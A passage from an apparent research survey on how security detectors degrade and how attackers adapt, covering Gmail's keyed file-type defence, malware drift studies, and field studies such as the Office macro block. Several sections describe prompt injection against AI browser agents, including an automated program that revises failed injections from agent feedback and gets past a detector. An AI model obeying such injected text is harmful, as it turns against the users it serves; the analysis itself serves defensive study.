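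The team therefore used a single round and scrambled each block separately. If two PDFs begin with the same 16 bytes, those bytes look the same after scrambling, and the model can learn to recognise them. Linking each block to the one before, as encryption often does, reduced accuracy too much.

An attacker can copy this whole procedure except for the key. Hidden byte positions left a few thousand possibilities worth trying, but AES has at least 2¹²⁸ keys, and a model trained with the wrong key responds to different patterns. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes earlier work that applied the idea to images. Researchers shuffled pixels according to a secret key, and attacks transferred less well between models with different keys.

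To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained 512 models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 bytes changed, 20% of the files also fooled the defended model. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier 90% at 13 bytes, because the tests differed. The earlier attacker had the exact model and had to keep the files working, while this one had only substitutes, and the paper does not mention a requirement that the files still open.

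The keyed defence also faced a weaker test than hidden preprocessing did. The attacker who defeated hidden preprocessing trained up to eight times as many models and, in one version of the test, could send test files to the private model. The paper acknowledges that someone who can attack the defended model directly will do better than 20%, and that a large enough search by trial and error could defeat the defence. Nobody outside the team appears to have published a test of it.

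Changing fifty bytes is not much work for an attacker either. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file. They concede that the number of bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, and that enough random changes can fool the defended model. The 20% is also a share of files, so an attacker who prepared ten different files could expect Magika to misidentify about two, although Gmail's other checks might still stop them.

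The defence adds very little processing time. One round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file, while Fratantonio and colleagues measured 5.77 milliseconds for Magika itself when it processed files in bulk. At 300 billion files a week, a full microsecond each would take about 83 hours, or half a week on one processor. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Nasr and colleagues write that accuracy fell significantly as they added rounds and that one round did not heavily affect it, but they give no percentage in the text for the version in Gmail.

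Google also has to keep the key secret. If it leaked, Google would have to replace it and train a new model. Training the original Magika took just under seven days on a machine with one graphics card, so recovery could be fairly quick if Google noticed the leak.

### What the team measured in Gmail

Almost all of the evidence comes from the laboratory. The paper describes two observations from the live service, both made before the defence was in place. Gmail handled several test files as the public model predicted, and it delivered the altered PDF. The success rates and accuracy figures come from models running outside the mail system. The team measured the delay on standard production hardware but does not report measuring it on live mail.

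The paper's summary is misleading on this point. It gives the figure of 20% at 50 bytes for "our defended production model", but the experiment used models that the team had trained with different keys. Gmail's model has the same design, so the result is still relevant, but as a prediction about Gmail rather than a measurement of it.

Nasr and colleagues also describe the outcome with varying confidence. In one passage they say the attacks are "unlikely to remain effective" against Gmail, and in another they say none of them still work. They do not say whether they sent the altered PDF again after the change. Resending it would have been a small test, with the researchers still acting as the attackers, but it would have been the only test of the defence in live use.

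The defence protects Gmail's private model but not the public one. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month, and VirusTotal also uses Magika. An organisation that routes its files with the public model gives attackers the same advantage they had against Gmail, unless it trains a private version. The team has published the training code but not the training data. If criminals ever adopt this attack, the defence may lead them to target those organisations instead of Gmail.

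### The missing record

Google has published before-and-after figures for Gmail in the past. When it introduced its scanner for Office documents at the end of 2019, it reported that daily detection of documents with malicious scripts rose by 10%, and by 150% for attacks that arrive in sudden bursts. Those figures leave out false alarms and cover only the first months, but they show that the company can compare its scanners' results on live mail. A field evaluation of the Magika defence over time would have needed:

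- the share of attachments that went to the wrong scanner before and after the change, for each type of file
- an estimate of how much malware Gmail delivered in each period
- the number of harmless attachments it blocked
- the number of files that somebody had altered to mislead the public model, and what those senders tried next
- the time until an attacker first got past the defended model, and how long Google took to respond
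- the dates of any changes to the key, the model or the other scanners

The malware figures would be hard to interpret without a count of altered files. Even if the defence worked, the amount of malware delivered might not fall, either because no criminals were using the weakness or because attackers had tried, failed and switched to another method. Google could look for altered files by running the public and private models on the same attachments, because a file made to fool the public model should often get its correct label from the private one. Analysts would have to check a sample of the disagreements, since most would be ordinary mistakes.

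No such record seems to have appeared. *Announcing Magika 1.0*, published in November 2025, describes a faster program that handles twice as many file types, but does not mention the attack or the defence. *Magika*'s project page says Google uses it on hundreds of billions of files a week and reports about 99% accuracy on test files, but gives no results against attackers. A co-author's web page about the study by Nasr and colleagues confirms the deployment and adds no later findings. *Google confirms Gmail security flaw that lets malware through* (Kantra, 2026) reports a different gap in Gmail's attachment scanning, which is not evidence for or against the Magika defence.

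## Measuring how a detector performs on later attacks

Outsiders cannot see how Gmail's defence has performed over time, but anyone with examples of attacks labelled by date can estimate how a detector would have performed. They train it on examples from before a certain date, test it on later ones, and score each later month separately. This time-ordered test needs no access to a live system. It also keeps the detector from training on examples newer than those it is tested on, which is a common way of overstating accuracy.

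### Training on the future

Researchers often test a detector by shuffling their data and dividing it into ten parts. They train on nine parts, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Suppose a new family of malware appears in March, and the data contain 50 variants of it. A random split puts about 45 of them in the training data, so the rest are easy to recognise. A detector released in February would have had to recognise all 50 without training on any of them.

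Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters for Android malware. They collected 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two published detectors. DREBIN looks for features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models how an app's functions call one another. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall R (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

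F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| How the team divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split into ten parts | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The team set three rules for a realistic test. Every training example must be older than every test example. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by looking for a function that Android introduced after the malware appeared. The share of malware in the test must also match its share among apps in actual use, which the team put at 10% for Android after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

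Breaking the last rule can hide the ageing completely. When the team used 90% malware in both training and testing, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the apps in time order. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95, because it would have caught all the malware and 90% of its alarms would have been correct. MaMaDroid's developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on a test with 86% malware.

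Labels can also contain information that was not available when a detector was trained. Antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle, so Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 to get reliable labels. But an operator who trained a detector in January 2015 would not have had settled verdicts on apps from 2014. Even a careful time-ordered test may therefore overstate a detector's performance somewhat.

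### One number for a whole period

To compare detectors that age at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time (AUT). If f(1), f(2), …, f(N) are a detector's scores in N successive periods, then

AUT = [1/(N−1)] × Σ from k=1 to N−1 of [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2

A perfect detector has an AUT of 1. Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.675. The AUT is the mean of these three averages, about 0.76.

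The same four scores in reverse order, from a detector that was improving, also give 0.76. So do scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10, although that detector has become almost useless by the fourth month. The first and last months count half as much as the others, so a collapse in the last month has little effect on the result. An operator deciding when to retrain would learn more from the month in which the score first fell below an acceptable level.

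AUT also has the weaknesses of the score it averages. When the team raised the share of malware in DREBIN's training data from 10% to 25%, the detector's AUT over 24 months rose from 0.58 to 0.62. Missed malware fell from 3,851 apps to 2,815, but false alarms more than doubled, from 965 to 2,156. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed malicious app.

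A ranking by AUT may not suit every operator. A neural network using the same features as DREBIN had the higher AUT, at 0.64, but DREBIN did better in the first few months. A company that retrained its detector every quarter might reasonably have preferred DREBIN.

### Recent results

The apps in that study are now at least ten years old. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They also added case studies of Windows programs and PDFs, where they found weaker drift.

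More recent Windows results also show a fairly slow decline. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a widely used type of detector had an F1 of 0.948 on files from June to September 2023. Its F1 fell to 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 in the next three periods, the last ending in December 2024.

Android detectors have done much worse over longer periods. *Moirae* (2026) describes a test of several detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. But *MARD* (2026) reports 71.4% for CL-Malware on apps from 2021, also from a chronological test. The two results for the same detector differ by about ten points, so comparing figures across papers is not a reliable way to rank detectors.

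*Moirae* also proposes a detector, which relies on a language model and needs no training on old malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% throughout, though it found only about 77% of the malware from 2021. The rule that training data must be older than test data is hard to enforce for such a system. A recent language model's training data may include articles about the malware of 2021, and its developer may be unable to rule this out.

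Most of this work on Android stops in 2021 or 2022, but *CITADEL* (2025) uses LAMDA, a collection of about a million apps dated from 2013 to 2025 that was designed for studying drift. Detectors in other fields also deteriorate over time. Some malware generates many domain names for contacting its operators, and *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of such names got worse within one or two years, even when trained on data from 2023.

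In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools, with fixed settings, on 6,420 malicious packages from NPM, a public library of JavaScript code. One detector, a decision tree called SAP, caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The static version of another tool, Packj, caught more than 97% in every period. This stability is of little use, because it comes from flagging most packages, including harmless ones. Combining Packj with a second tool added 6,015 false alarms on 7,288 harmless packages.

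The NPM study cannot show whether false alarms also changed over the years. Its harmless examples are the latest versions of popular packages, so they have no counterparts from 2021 or 2023.

### Retraining, selective labelling and rejection

Retraining a detector on new examples can counter ageing, but somebody has to label them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine about 80 apps a day by hand. *DRMD* (2025) compares this with an estimate that up to 10,000 apps are submitted to Google Play daily.

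In selective labelling, also called active learning, analysts label only the examples likely to improve the detector most, often those with scores closest to the threshold. In rejection, the detector makes no decision on uncertain inputs and quarantines them until a person has looked at them. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the options for DREBIN over 24 months. The days of work in the table assume 80 apps a day.

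| Method | Apps to label or inspect | Days of work | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Label 1% of new apps each month | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| Label 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| Label 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |
| Reject uncertain apps, no retraining | 10,283 | 129 | 0.72 |

The first nine days of labelling produced more than half of the possible improvement. Rejection improved performance about as much as labelling 1% of apps, but left analysts with 14 times as many apps to inspect. For MaMaDroid, rejecting 3,595 apps lowered the AUT from 0.32 to 0.28.

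Rejection only works if a detector is uncertain when it is wrong. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three publicly released prompt injection detectors. Their average confidence that the attacks they missed were harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00, whether they missed 1% of the attacks in a test or 97%. An operator who sent doubtful inputs to an analyst would have caught hardly any of these missed attacks.

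*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing which examples to label. On Windows files from 2017 and 2018, a detector that never retrained caught an average of 56.6% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Labelling every new file raised this to 86.7%. Labelling 10% gave 85.5% with the best method and 79.0% with random selection. With only 1% labelled, one method did slightly worse than no retraining, because a few unrepresentative examples can distort the detector.

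The Android results followed a similar pattern, with smaller gains. However, the dates given for the Android training data (2017 to 2021) and test data (January 2020 to June 2022) overlap. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, that part of the study breaks the basic rule that training data in a time-ordered test must predate the test data.

Cutting the number of labels needed by 90% can still leave too many files to label by hand. The Windows collection has 1.5 million files, and one company labelling a tenth of them at 80 a day would need about 1,900 days. Operators would have to rely heavily on automatic verdicts from antivirus products.

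To reduce the need for human labelling, a detector can label new examples itself and train on those labels. When Minnei and colleagues tried this alone on the Windows files, the detector caught at most 52.3% of the malware, less than if it had never retrained, because its mistakes went back into the training data. Adding self-labelled examples did help when analysts had also labelled 1% or 2%. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that self-labelling can delay a detector's decline but that human labels may eventually become necessary.

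Self-labelling worked much better for jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught an average of 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining. Retraining it every week on its own labels raised the average to 99.7%, the same as weekly retraining on correct labels.

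The results probably differ from those for malware because these jailbreaks changed slowly, and partly because of how the researchers assembled them. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are samples from only 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers simulated each day's attacks by drawing prompts according to their votes, so the detector kept receiving the same prompts. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

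Piet and colleagues recognised that a completely new kind of jailbreak could defeat self-labelling, so they built a second check for that case. It replaces the harmful question in a suspicious prompt with each of ten others in turn, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a model gives. This check missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector, but it found some computer-generated jailbreaks that the detector had missed.

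### Dated prompt injections from a browser agent

Dated examples of real prompt injections have been much scarcer than dated malware. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) takes most of its examples from pages read by a deployed browser agent, an AI system that opens web pages and acts on them for a user. The pages date from 1 September 2025 to 21 September 2026. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser.

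The team started with about 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged. Each day they added as many as 3,000 pages that matched any of 25 text patterns, which brought the total to 1.15 million. After removing duplicates, they asked three language models, twice each, whether a page contained a working injection, and kept the 58,036 pages where at least four of the six answers were yes. They replaced private information on the pages, left the injections unchanged, and made a clean copy of each page for comparison. Further checks reduced the collection to 32,187 pairs of pages from live websites.

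For their analysis over time, Chen and colleagues counted each distinct injection once, on the earliest date they had for it, and kept the 30,552 with consistent labels. They also counted combinations of attack type, position on the page and attacker's goal. One combination might be a fake policy update in a shared document that tries to extract private data. The last column of the table shows their count of new combinations divided by the number of injections.

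| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 128 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 21 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 10 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 10 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks "keep diversifying", since 133 combinations appeared for the first time in 2026. The counts are weak evidence for this. Repeated sampling from an unchanging mixture of injections would also keep turning up new, rare combinations at a falling rate, and the rate in the table does fall. A simple check is to shuffle the dates at random and count again. If the shuffled data produced about as many new combinations in 2026, there would be no reason to think that attackers had changed anything.

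The mix of attack types is better evidence of change. Role manipulation, where the injected text gives the agent a new role, rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. This rise could still reflect a change in which pages people sent the agent to read.

It could also reflect the product's own detector, because a page could enter the collection only if the classifier flagged it or it matched one of the text patterns. The collection therefore lacks injections that got past both, which are the ones a researcher studying evasion would most want. The language models' votes also removed any injection that most of the models failed to recognise. If the company improved its classifier during the year, some attack types may have become more common in the collection only because the classifier had learned to detect them.

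The dates are also approximate, because they record when the agent came across an injection, and the web crawl described earlier found many that had been online for a year or more. Some of the "new" combinations of 2026 may therefore be older than the collection.

When attacks are dated, researchers can train a detector on those from before a cutoff and test it on later ones. Chen and colleagues recommend such tests but do not report one. They also do not say that their division of the data, into 29,500 pairs for training and 9,175 for testing, follows the dates. Their small detector reached an F1 of 0.98 on the HTML test pages, compared with 0.92 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no training on the collection. Some of that lead may come from the small detector's training on injections from the same months as the test. The researchers already have what they need to run a cutoff test, which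 would measure how much.

The small detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean HTML pages. Half of the test pages contain an injection, far more than in ordinary browsing, so its F1 would be much lower in live use.

### Drift or adaptation

A falling score shows that later inputs differ from earlier ones in ways that affect the detector, but not why they differ. Attackers may have changed their methods because they noticed the detector, or for other reasons, such as a new tool or a different kind of victim. Harmless software also changes as developers add features. Sometimes only the data collection has changed. The Windows files in the study by Minnei and colleagues came from two dataset releases that used different selection methods, which may explain part of the apparent decline.

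A detector can perform worse on later attacks even when attackers are not trying to evade it. Guo and colleagues tested ProfMal, an NPM detector published in 2025, and found that it caught 90% of the malicious packages from 2021 and 66% of those from 2023. Attackers in 2023 could not have been trying to evade ProfMal, because it did not yet exist.

Guo and colleagues attribute it to simpler malware. The average number of sensitive function calls in a malicious package fell from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023, which made the packages look more like harmless ones. The share of malicious packages using any evasion technique also fell, from 37.8% up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024 and 2025. NPM did not scan packages before publication, so attackers had little need to disguise their code. This explanation is plausible, although some attackers may have simplified their code because other scanners had been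 catching more elaborate code.

An operator could set up a similar comparison on purpose by training two detectors of different designs on the same data, then using one to block attacks while the other runs unnoticed in shadow mode. Suppose both catch 90% of attacks at first, and six months later the blocking detector catches 70% and the shadow detector 82%. Ordinary drift should affect both, so it would account for 8 of the 20 points the blocking detector lost. The other 12 would be a first estimate of how much attackers' adaptation reduced detection.

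The estimate would be rough. Different designs may lose accuracy at different rates, though the operator could check this on older data. A trick that fools the visible detector may also fool the hidden one, as often happened with the file-type models in the Gmail study, and the operator would then mistake some adaptation for ordinary drift. The operator would also need an independent way of finding attacks that both detectors missed.

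False alarms on harmless inputs can also help explain why a detector misses more attacks. If an Android update changes how all apps look to the detector, false alarms will probably rise along with missed malware. If only the misses rise, the attackers are more likely to have changed something. They may not have been responding to the detector, though, and a stronger test would need a change in the defence itself, such as its release.

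Researchers could also examine which attack features have changed. Minnei and colleagues checked whether each feature still indicated malware or harmless software in the next batch of data. Detectors generally did better when more features were stable, with a correlation of 0.58 for Android and 0.72 for Windows. If attackers are adapting to a particular detector, the features it relies on most should change faster than equally informative features it does not use. Minnei and colleagues did not test this.

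A remedy for drift may do little against adaptation. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes a three-year test in which selective labelling gave the best results on later malware, but attacks designed to evade the detector still succeeded most of the time. Training on such attacks made the detector hard to evade, but its performance still declined over time almost as much as before.

Replaying stored attacks, as time-ordered tests do, cannot measure adaptation to the detector under test, because nobody rewrites a blocked attack and tries again.

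Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection against seven AI agents, and the original text succeeded in between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. They then had a program revise each failed injection based on the agent's responses, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

The team repeated the experiment with their small detector protecting one of the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, which would look like strong protection in a replay test. But it reduced the success rate of the program that revised its attacks only from 93.6% to 84.2%. As in other laboratory tests, the program got faster feedback than most real attackers would.

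## Field studies of how attackers respond to a new defence

The release of a defence can sometimes show how attackers respond to it, which a replay test cannot. The operator knows the date of the switch, so a researcher can compare outcomes before and after it. This is a natural experiment, a study of a change that somebody made for reasons other than research. A good one also has a comparison group without the defence, to indicate what would have happened anyway, and follows outcomes long enough for attackers to notice the change and try something else. Google released Gmail's defence against altered files but has published no follow-up.

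### How detection can improve while harm rises

Suppose an organisation faces 1,000 phishing emails a month and its filter catches 95% of them. The organisation then installs a better filter, and many of the phishers switch to text messages.

| | Attacks | Caught | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, email | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| After, email | 400 | 99% | 4 |
| After, text messages | 600 | 60% | 240 |
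| After, total | 1,000 | 75.6% | 244 |

The organisation suffers almost five times as many successful attacks as before, even though a study of the email filter would correctly show that successful email attacks fell from 50 to 4. To be no worse off than before, the organisation would have to catch about 92% of the text messages.

Displacement should usually do less damage than this. If attackers had known that text messages worked so well, they would already have been sending them, so a new filter more often forces them onto a less effective method. But the filter also gives them a reason to look for a better one, and the only way to know whether they find it is to measure what happens.

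### Comparing protected and unprotected users

With a comparison group, the usual estimate of a defence's effect is the difference between two changes:

effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of successful attacks on protected users before and after the release, and U₁ and U₂ are the numbers for unprotected users. If both groups suffer 100 successful attacks a month before the release, and afterwards the protected group suffers 60 while the unprotected group still suffers 100, the estimate is −40 attacks a month. This estimate is right as long as the two groups would have changed in the same way without the defence.

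That assumption fails when attackers move between the groups. If attackers who can no longer reach protected users turn to unprotected ones, the new figures might be 60 and 130. The estimate grows to −70, although the total has fallen only from 200 to 190. The estimate can also be too small. Attackers who cannot tell who has the defence may find the whole campaign less profitable and give up, leaving 60 and 80. The estimate is then only −20, although the total has fallen by 60. Readers can see which of these happened if the study reports both groups' totals.

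Random assignment makes the protected and unprotected groups alike at the start, but it does not keep attackers from moving between them. It can still help show whether a defence becomes less effective over time. An operator could withhold the defence from a random 5% of users and track the gap in successful attacks per user between the two groups. If the gap shrinks over a year, the defence has become less useful against the attacks then in circulation. A pilot that protects only 5% of users could overstate how long a defence lasts, because attackers who lose so few victims have little reason to adapt.

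An operator could directly measure whether attackers move to unprotected users by randomly assigning organisations to have none, a quarter or three quarters of their users protected. If unprotected employees suffer more attacks where most of their colleagues have the defence, attackers are probably changing targets within organisations. Attackers who move to a different organisation would still make the comparison less accurate.

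In a staggered release, groups get the defence on different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If attacks drop after each of several dates, coincidence is a less likely explanation. However, later groups face attackers who have already practised on earlier ones, so the defence may look weaker with each release. Attacks displaced from protected groups also land on those still waiting, which makes the early effect look too large. Groups that already have the defence are a poor comparison for later ones, since attackers may still be adapting to it there.

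No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised the release of a defence and then followed the attackers. In the nearest recent equivalent, *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, a game in which players write instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and use prompt injection to break into other players' accounts. Players could read the full text of every attack they received. When players returned within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. Afterwards, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

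The repair probably doesn't explain all of that drop. Each case begins with an attack that has just succeeded, and some variants of it would have failed the next time even if the defence had not changed. The comparison players were not selected for a recent success.

The study also found an unusual kind of displacement, in which victims reused attacks against other players. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10.0% against someone else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached them. The comparison group was therefore facing attacks sent by the players who had just made repairs. This matters less for success rates, which the researchers compared, than it would for a count of successful attacks. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others, which victims of crime seldom do.

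### Following a single series over time

When every user gets a defence on the same day, there may be no comparison group. An interrupted time series uses the earlier trend in its place:

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ

Yₜ is the outcome in month t, T is the month of release, and Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. b is the trend before the release, c is the immediate change at release, and d is the change in trend. If successful attacks had been steady at 100 a month, a defence with c = −40 and d = +5 would reduce them to 60 at once, but they would return to 100 after eight months. Comparing the monthly average before the release with the average after it would not show this recovery.

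*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) is an example from another field, a study of warnings against child sexual abuse material on the dark web. The researchers tested whether the rate at which people triggered a warning shifted suddenly or changed trend when a campaign began. They estimated that the odds fell by 8%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise, which is too wide to be evidence that the campaign left the rate unchanged.

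Attackers who switch to attacks that a time series doesn't count look the same in the data as attackers who have given up. In the invented example, a series that counted only phishing emails would show a lasting success. If the series covers all users but only some have the defence, attacks that shift from protected to unprotected users leave the total unchanged. The total is correct, but it doesn't show the benefit to the protected users.

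Other events around the release can also distort the estimate. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a live system for detecting passenger accounts that organised groups used to exploit promotions. In tests on stored data, the detector flagged thousands of accounts a day at the attack's peak in October and November. The company then paused some promotions, which suppressed the attack, and did not switch on the detector until 19 December, alongside other new rules. After that, detections peaked at about 300 a day and the attack never recovered. The detector may have helped to prevent a recovery, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the other rules.

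A study's result can depend on how long it follows attackers. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police action against websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40% for about six weeks at most, so it would have looked like a success in a study that ended after a month. The second wave had hardly any effect. More than half of the sites from the first wave came back, typically within a day, though with 80–90% fewer visitors. Police tend to act around Christmas, when attacks rise, so a fall in January may partly reflect the end of the holidays.

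An earlier campaign against these services had a comparison group. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search advertisements warning people in the UK that such attacks were illegal. According to earlier research described by Vu and colleagues, attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. This pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, although some of the rise elsewhere could have come from attackers switching away from UK targets. The police were discouraging attackers, not detecting attacks, so a filter's effect may last for a different length of time.

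### Buying Twitter accounts before and after a purge

Researchers can learn whether a defence has made attackers' work harder by buying from the attackers' suppliers. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The accounts, which spammers buy in bulk, cost a median of four cents each, and sellers delivered 70% of the orders within a day.

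The team used the purchases to work out how each seller registered accounts. A seller's software might combine names in a fixed pattern, complete the sign-up form within a second, or skip steps that real people usually take. A detector built on these patterns identified 95% of the purchased accounts and found several million more among those registered on Twitter in the previous year. Twitter then suspended the accounts in growing batches, checking for complaints as it went.

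Immediately afterwards, the researchers placed 16 orders with the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts that arrived. One seller wrote that "All of the stock got suspended", and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54% arrived suspended because sellers had started to replace their stock.

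Advertised prices did not rise appreciably after the purge, but suspensions made each working account more expensive for buyers who got no replacements. At four cents per account, a buyer who had 90% suspended paid 40 cents for each one that worked, ten times as much as before. With 54% suspended, the figure was about 9 cents. Some sellers promised to replace faulty accounts, so they may have borne part of this cost.

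The purge destroyed the sellers' stock of accounts, but they could still register new ones. Twitter had not yet built the detector into its sign-up process, so the study did not test how sellers would adapt to a permanent defence. Purchases made before the purge show that several sellers changed their registration methods at about the same time, around October and January. The researchers suspected that these sellers shared software or resold each other's accounts. Because such changes had happened before the purge, a similar change afterwards would not have proved that sellers were responding to it.

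The study had no comparison group. Many of the same sellers offered Facebook, Google and Yahoo accounts, and a rise in those sales might have revealed spammers moving to other services, but the researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts. They also followed known sellers, so they could have missed spammers moving to new sellers. The two-week follow-up was long enough to show the recovery beginning but not whether it was complete.

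### Microsoft's block on Office macros

Criminals long used macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, to install malware. Microsoft announced that it would block XL4 macros, an older type specific to Excel, by default, and then announced the same for VBA macros in files from the internet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Microsoft announces the block on XL4 macros |
| January 2022 | Excel starts to disable XL4 macros by default |
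| February 2022 | Microsoft announces the block on VBA macros |
| 12 April 2022 | The VBA block reaches users of a preview version |
| 7 July 2022 | Microsoft withdraws the VBA block |
| 27 July 2022 | The VBA block reaches the main version |
| 11 October 2022 | It reaches companies that update monthly |
| 10 January 2023 | It reaches companies that update twice a year |

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, compares malware campaigns in October 2021 and June 2022. The use of macro attachments fell by about 66%, while the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files inside them, rose by nearly 175%.

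The period ended before the VBA block reached most users. VBA campaigns alone fell from just under 70 to about 21, according to Proofpoint figures published by Computer Weekly, so the earlier XL4 block does not account for the whole decline. *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action*, a news report by Mello (2022), has a subheading that places the decline in the months "since Microsoft turned off macros by default", but the main release of the VBA block had begun only the day before the report appeared.

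The most likely explanation is that criminals reacted to the announcements. Their move to container files is stronger evidence for this than the timing. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office uses the mark to decide whether to block a macro. When a user opened a container file, the document inside did not carry the mark, so the block did not apply. Criminals who were not reacting to the block would have had less reason to prefer container files. Proofpoint also saw at least ten of the groups it tracked start using shortcut files after February 2022.

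Other factors also affected attackers' use of macros. The criminal group that spread the Emotet malware was active enough to cause a spike in XL4 campaigns in March 2022. The decline may also have begun before the VBA announcement. Netskope's *Microsoft’s Macro Reversal Invites a Resurgence of Office Malware* reports that Office documents made up 35% of the malware its platform detected in mid-2021, more than 25% for most of the second half of that year, and less than 15% from February 2022. An interrupted time series would have to allow for that earlier fall and should treat the announcement as the start of the intervention.

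According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, companies that updated twice a year got the VBA block more than five months after users of the main version. Microsoft could have compared infections in the two groups, but this could have missed the block's effect on criminals, who usually do not know which version the recipient of an attachment has. If the block had already led most of them to abandon macros, both groups would have received few macro attacks and the comparison would have found almost no benefit.

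Attackers kept changing techniques after the main release. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* describes a decline in one type of container file and a sharp rise in malicious OneNote files from January 2023. VirusTotal's *Malware Trends Report*, which uses different data, also identifies OneNote as the strongest new format that year, while Word and Excel became less common. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes groups copying each other's new techniques within weeks or months, with no single technique replacing macros. By 2025, SC Media reported, ClickFix was the most common way into organisations in Microsoft's data, at 47% of attacks. ClickFix tricks people into running a harmful command themselves, so it needs no attachment.

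These sources show that attackers switched to other methods, but not how much harm remained. They count campaigns, files or shares of attacks, and campaigns vary widely in how many people they infect. Criminals had to learn new methods and perhaps persuade victims to click more often, which may have protected many people. The size of that benefit is unknown without infection figures for all methods.

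### Planting phishing sites to test browser blocklists

Attackers and defences usually change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a result. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) kept the attacks nearly constant and repeatedly measured one defence, the blocklists that make browsers show a warning instead of a known phishing page.

The team first monitored 4,393 real phishing addresses that imitated PayPal. The blocklists failed to block 183 of them promptly, and the team studied how those pages avoided detection. With PayPal's permission, they then built 2,862 harmless imitations, launched them in six rounds from May 2019, and reported most of them to several anti-phishing organisations at once. For a week, automated browsers checked each site at least every ten minutes.

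Each round included 54 simple sites with no evasion. The table shows the percentage of these that each blocklist blocked within the week.

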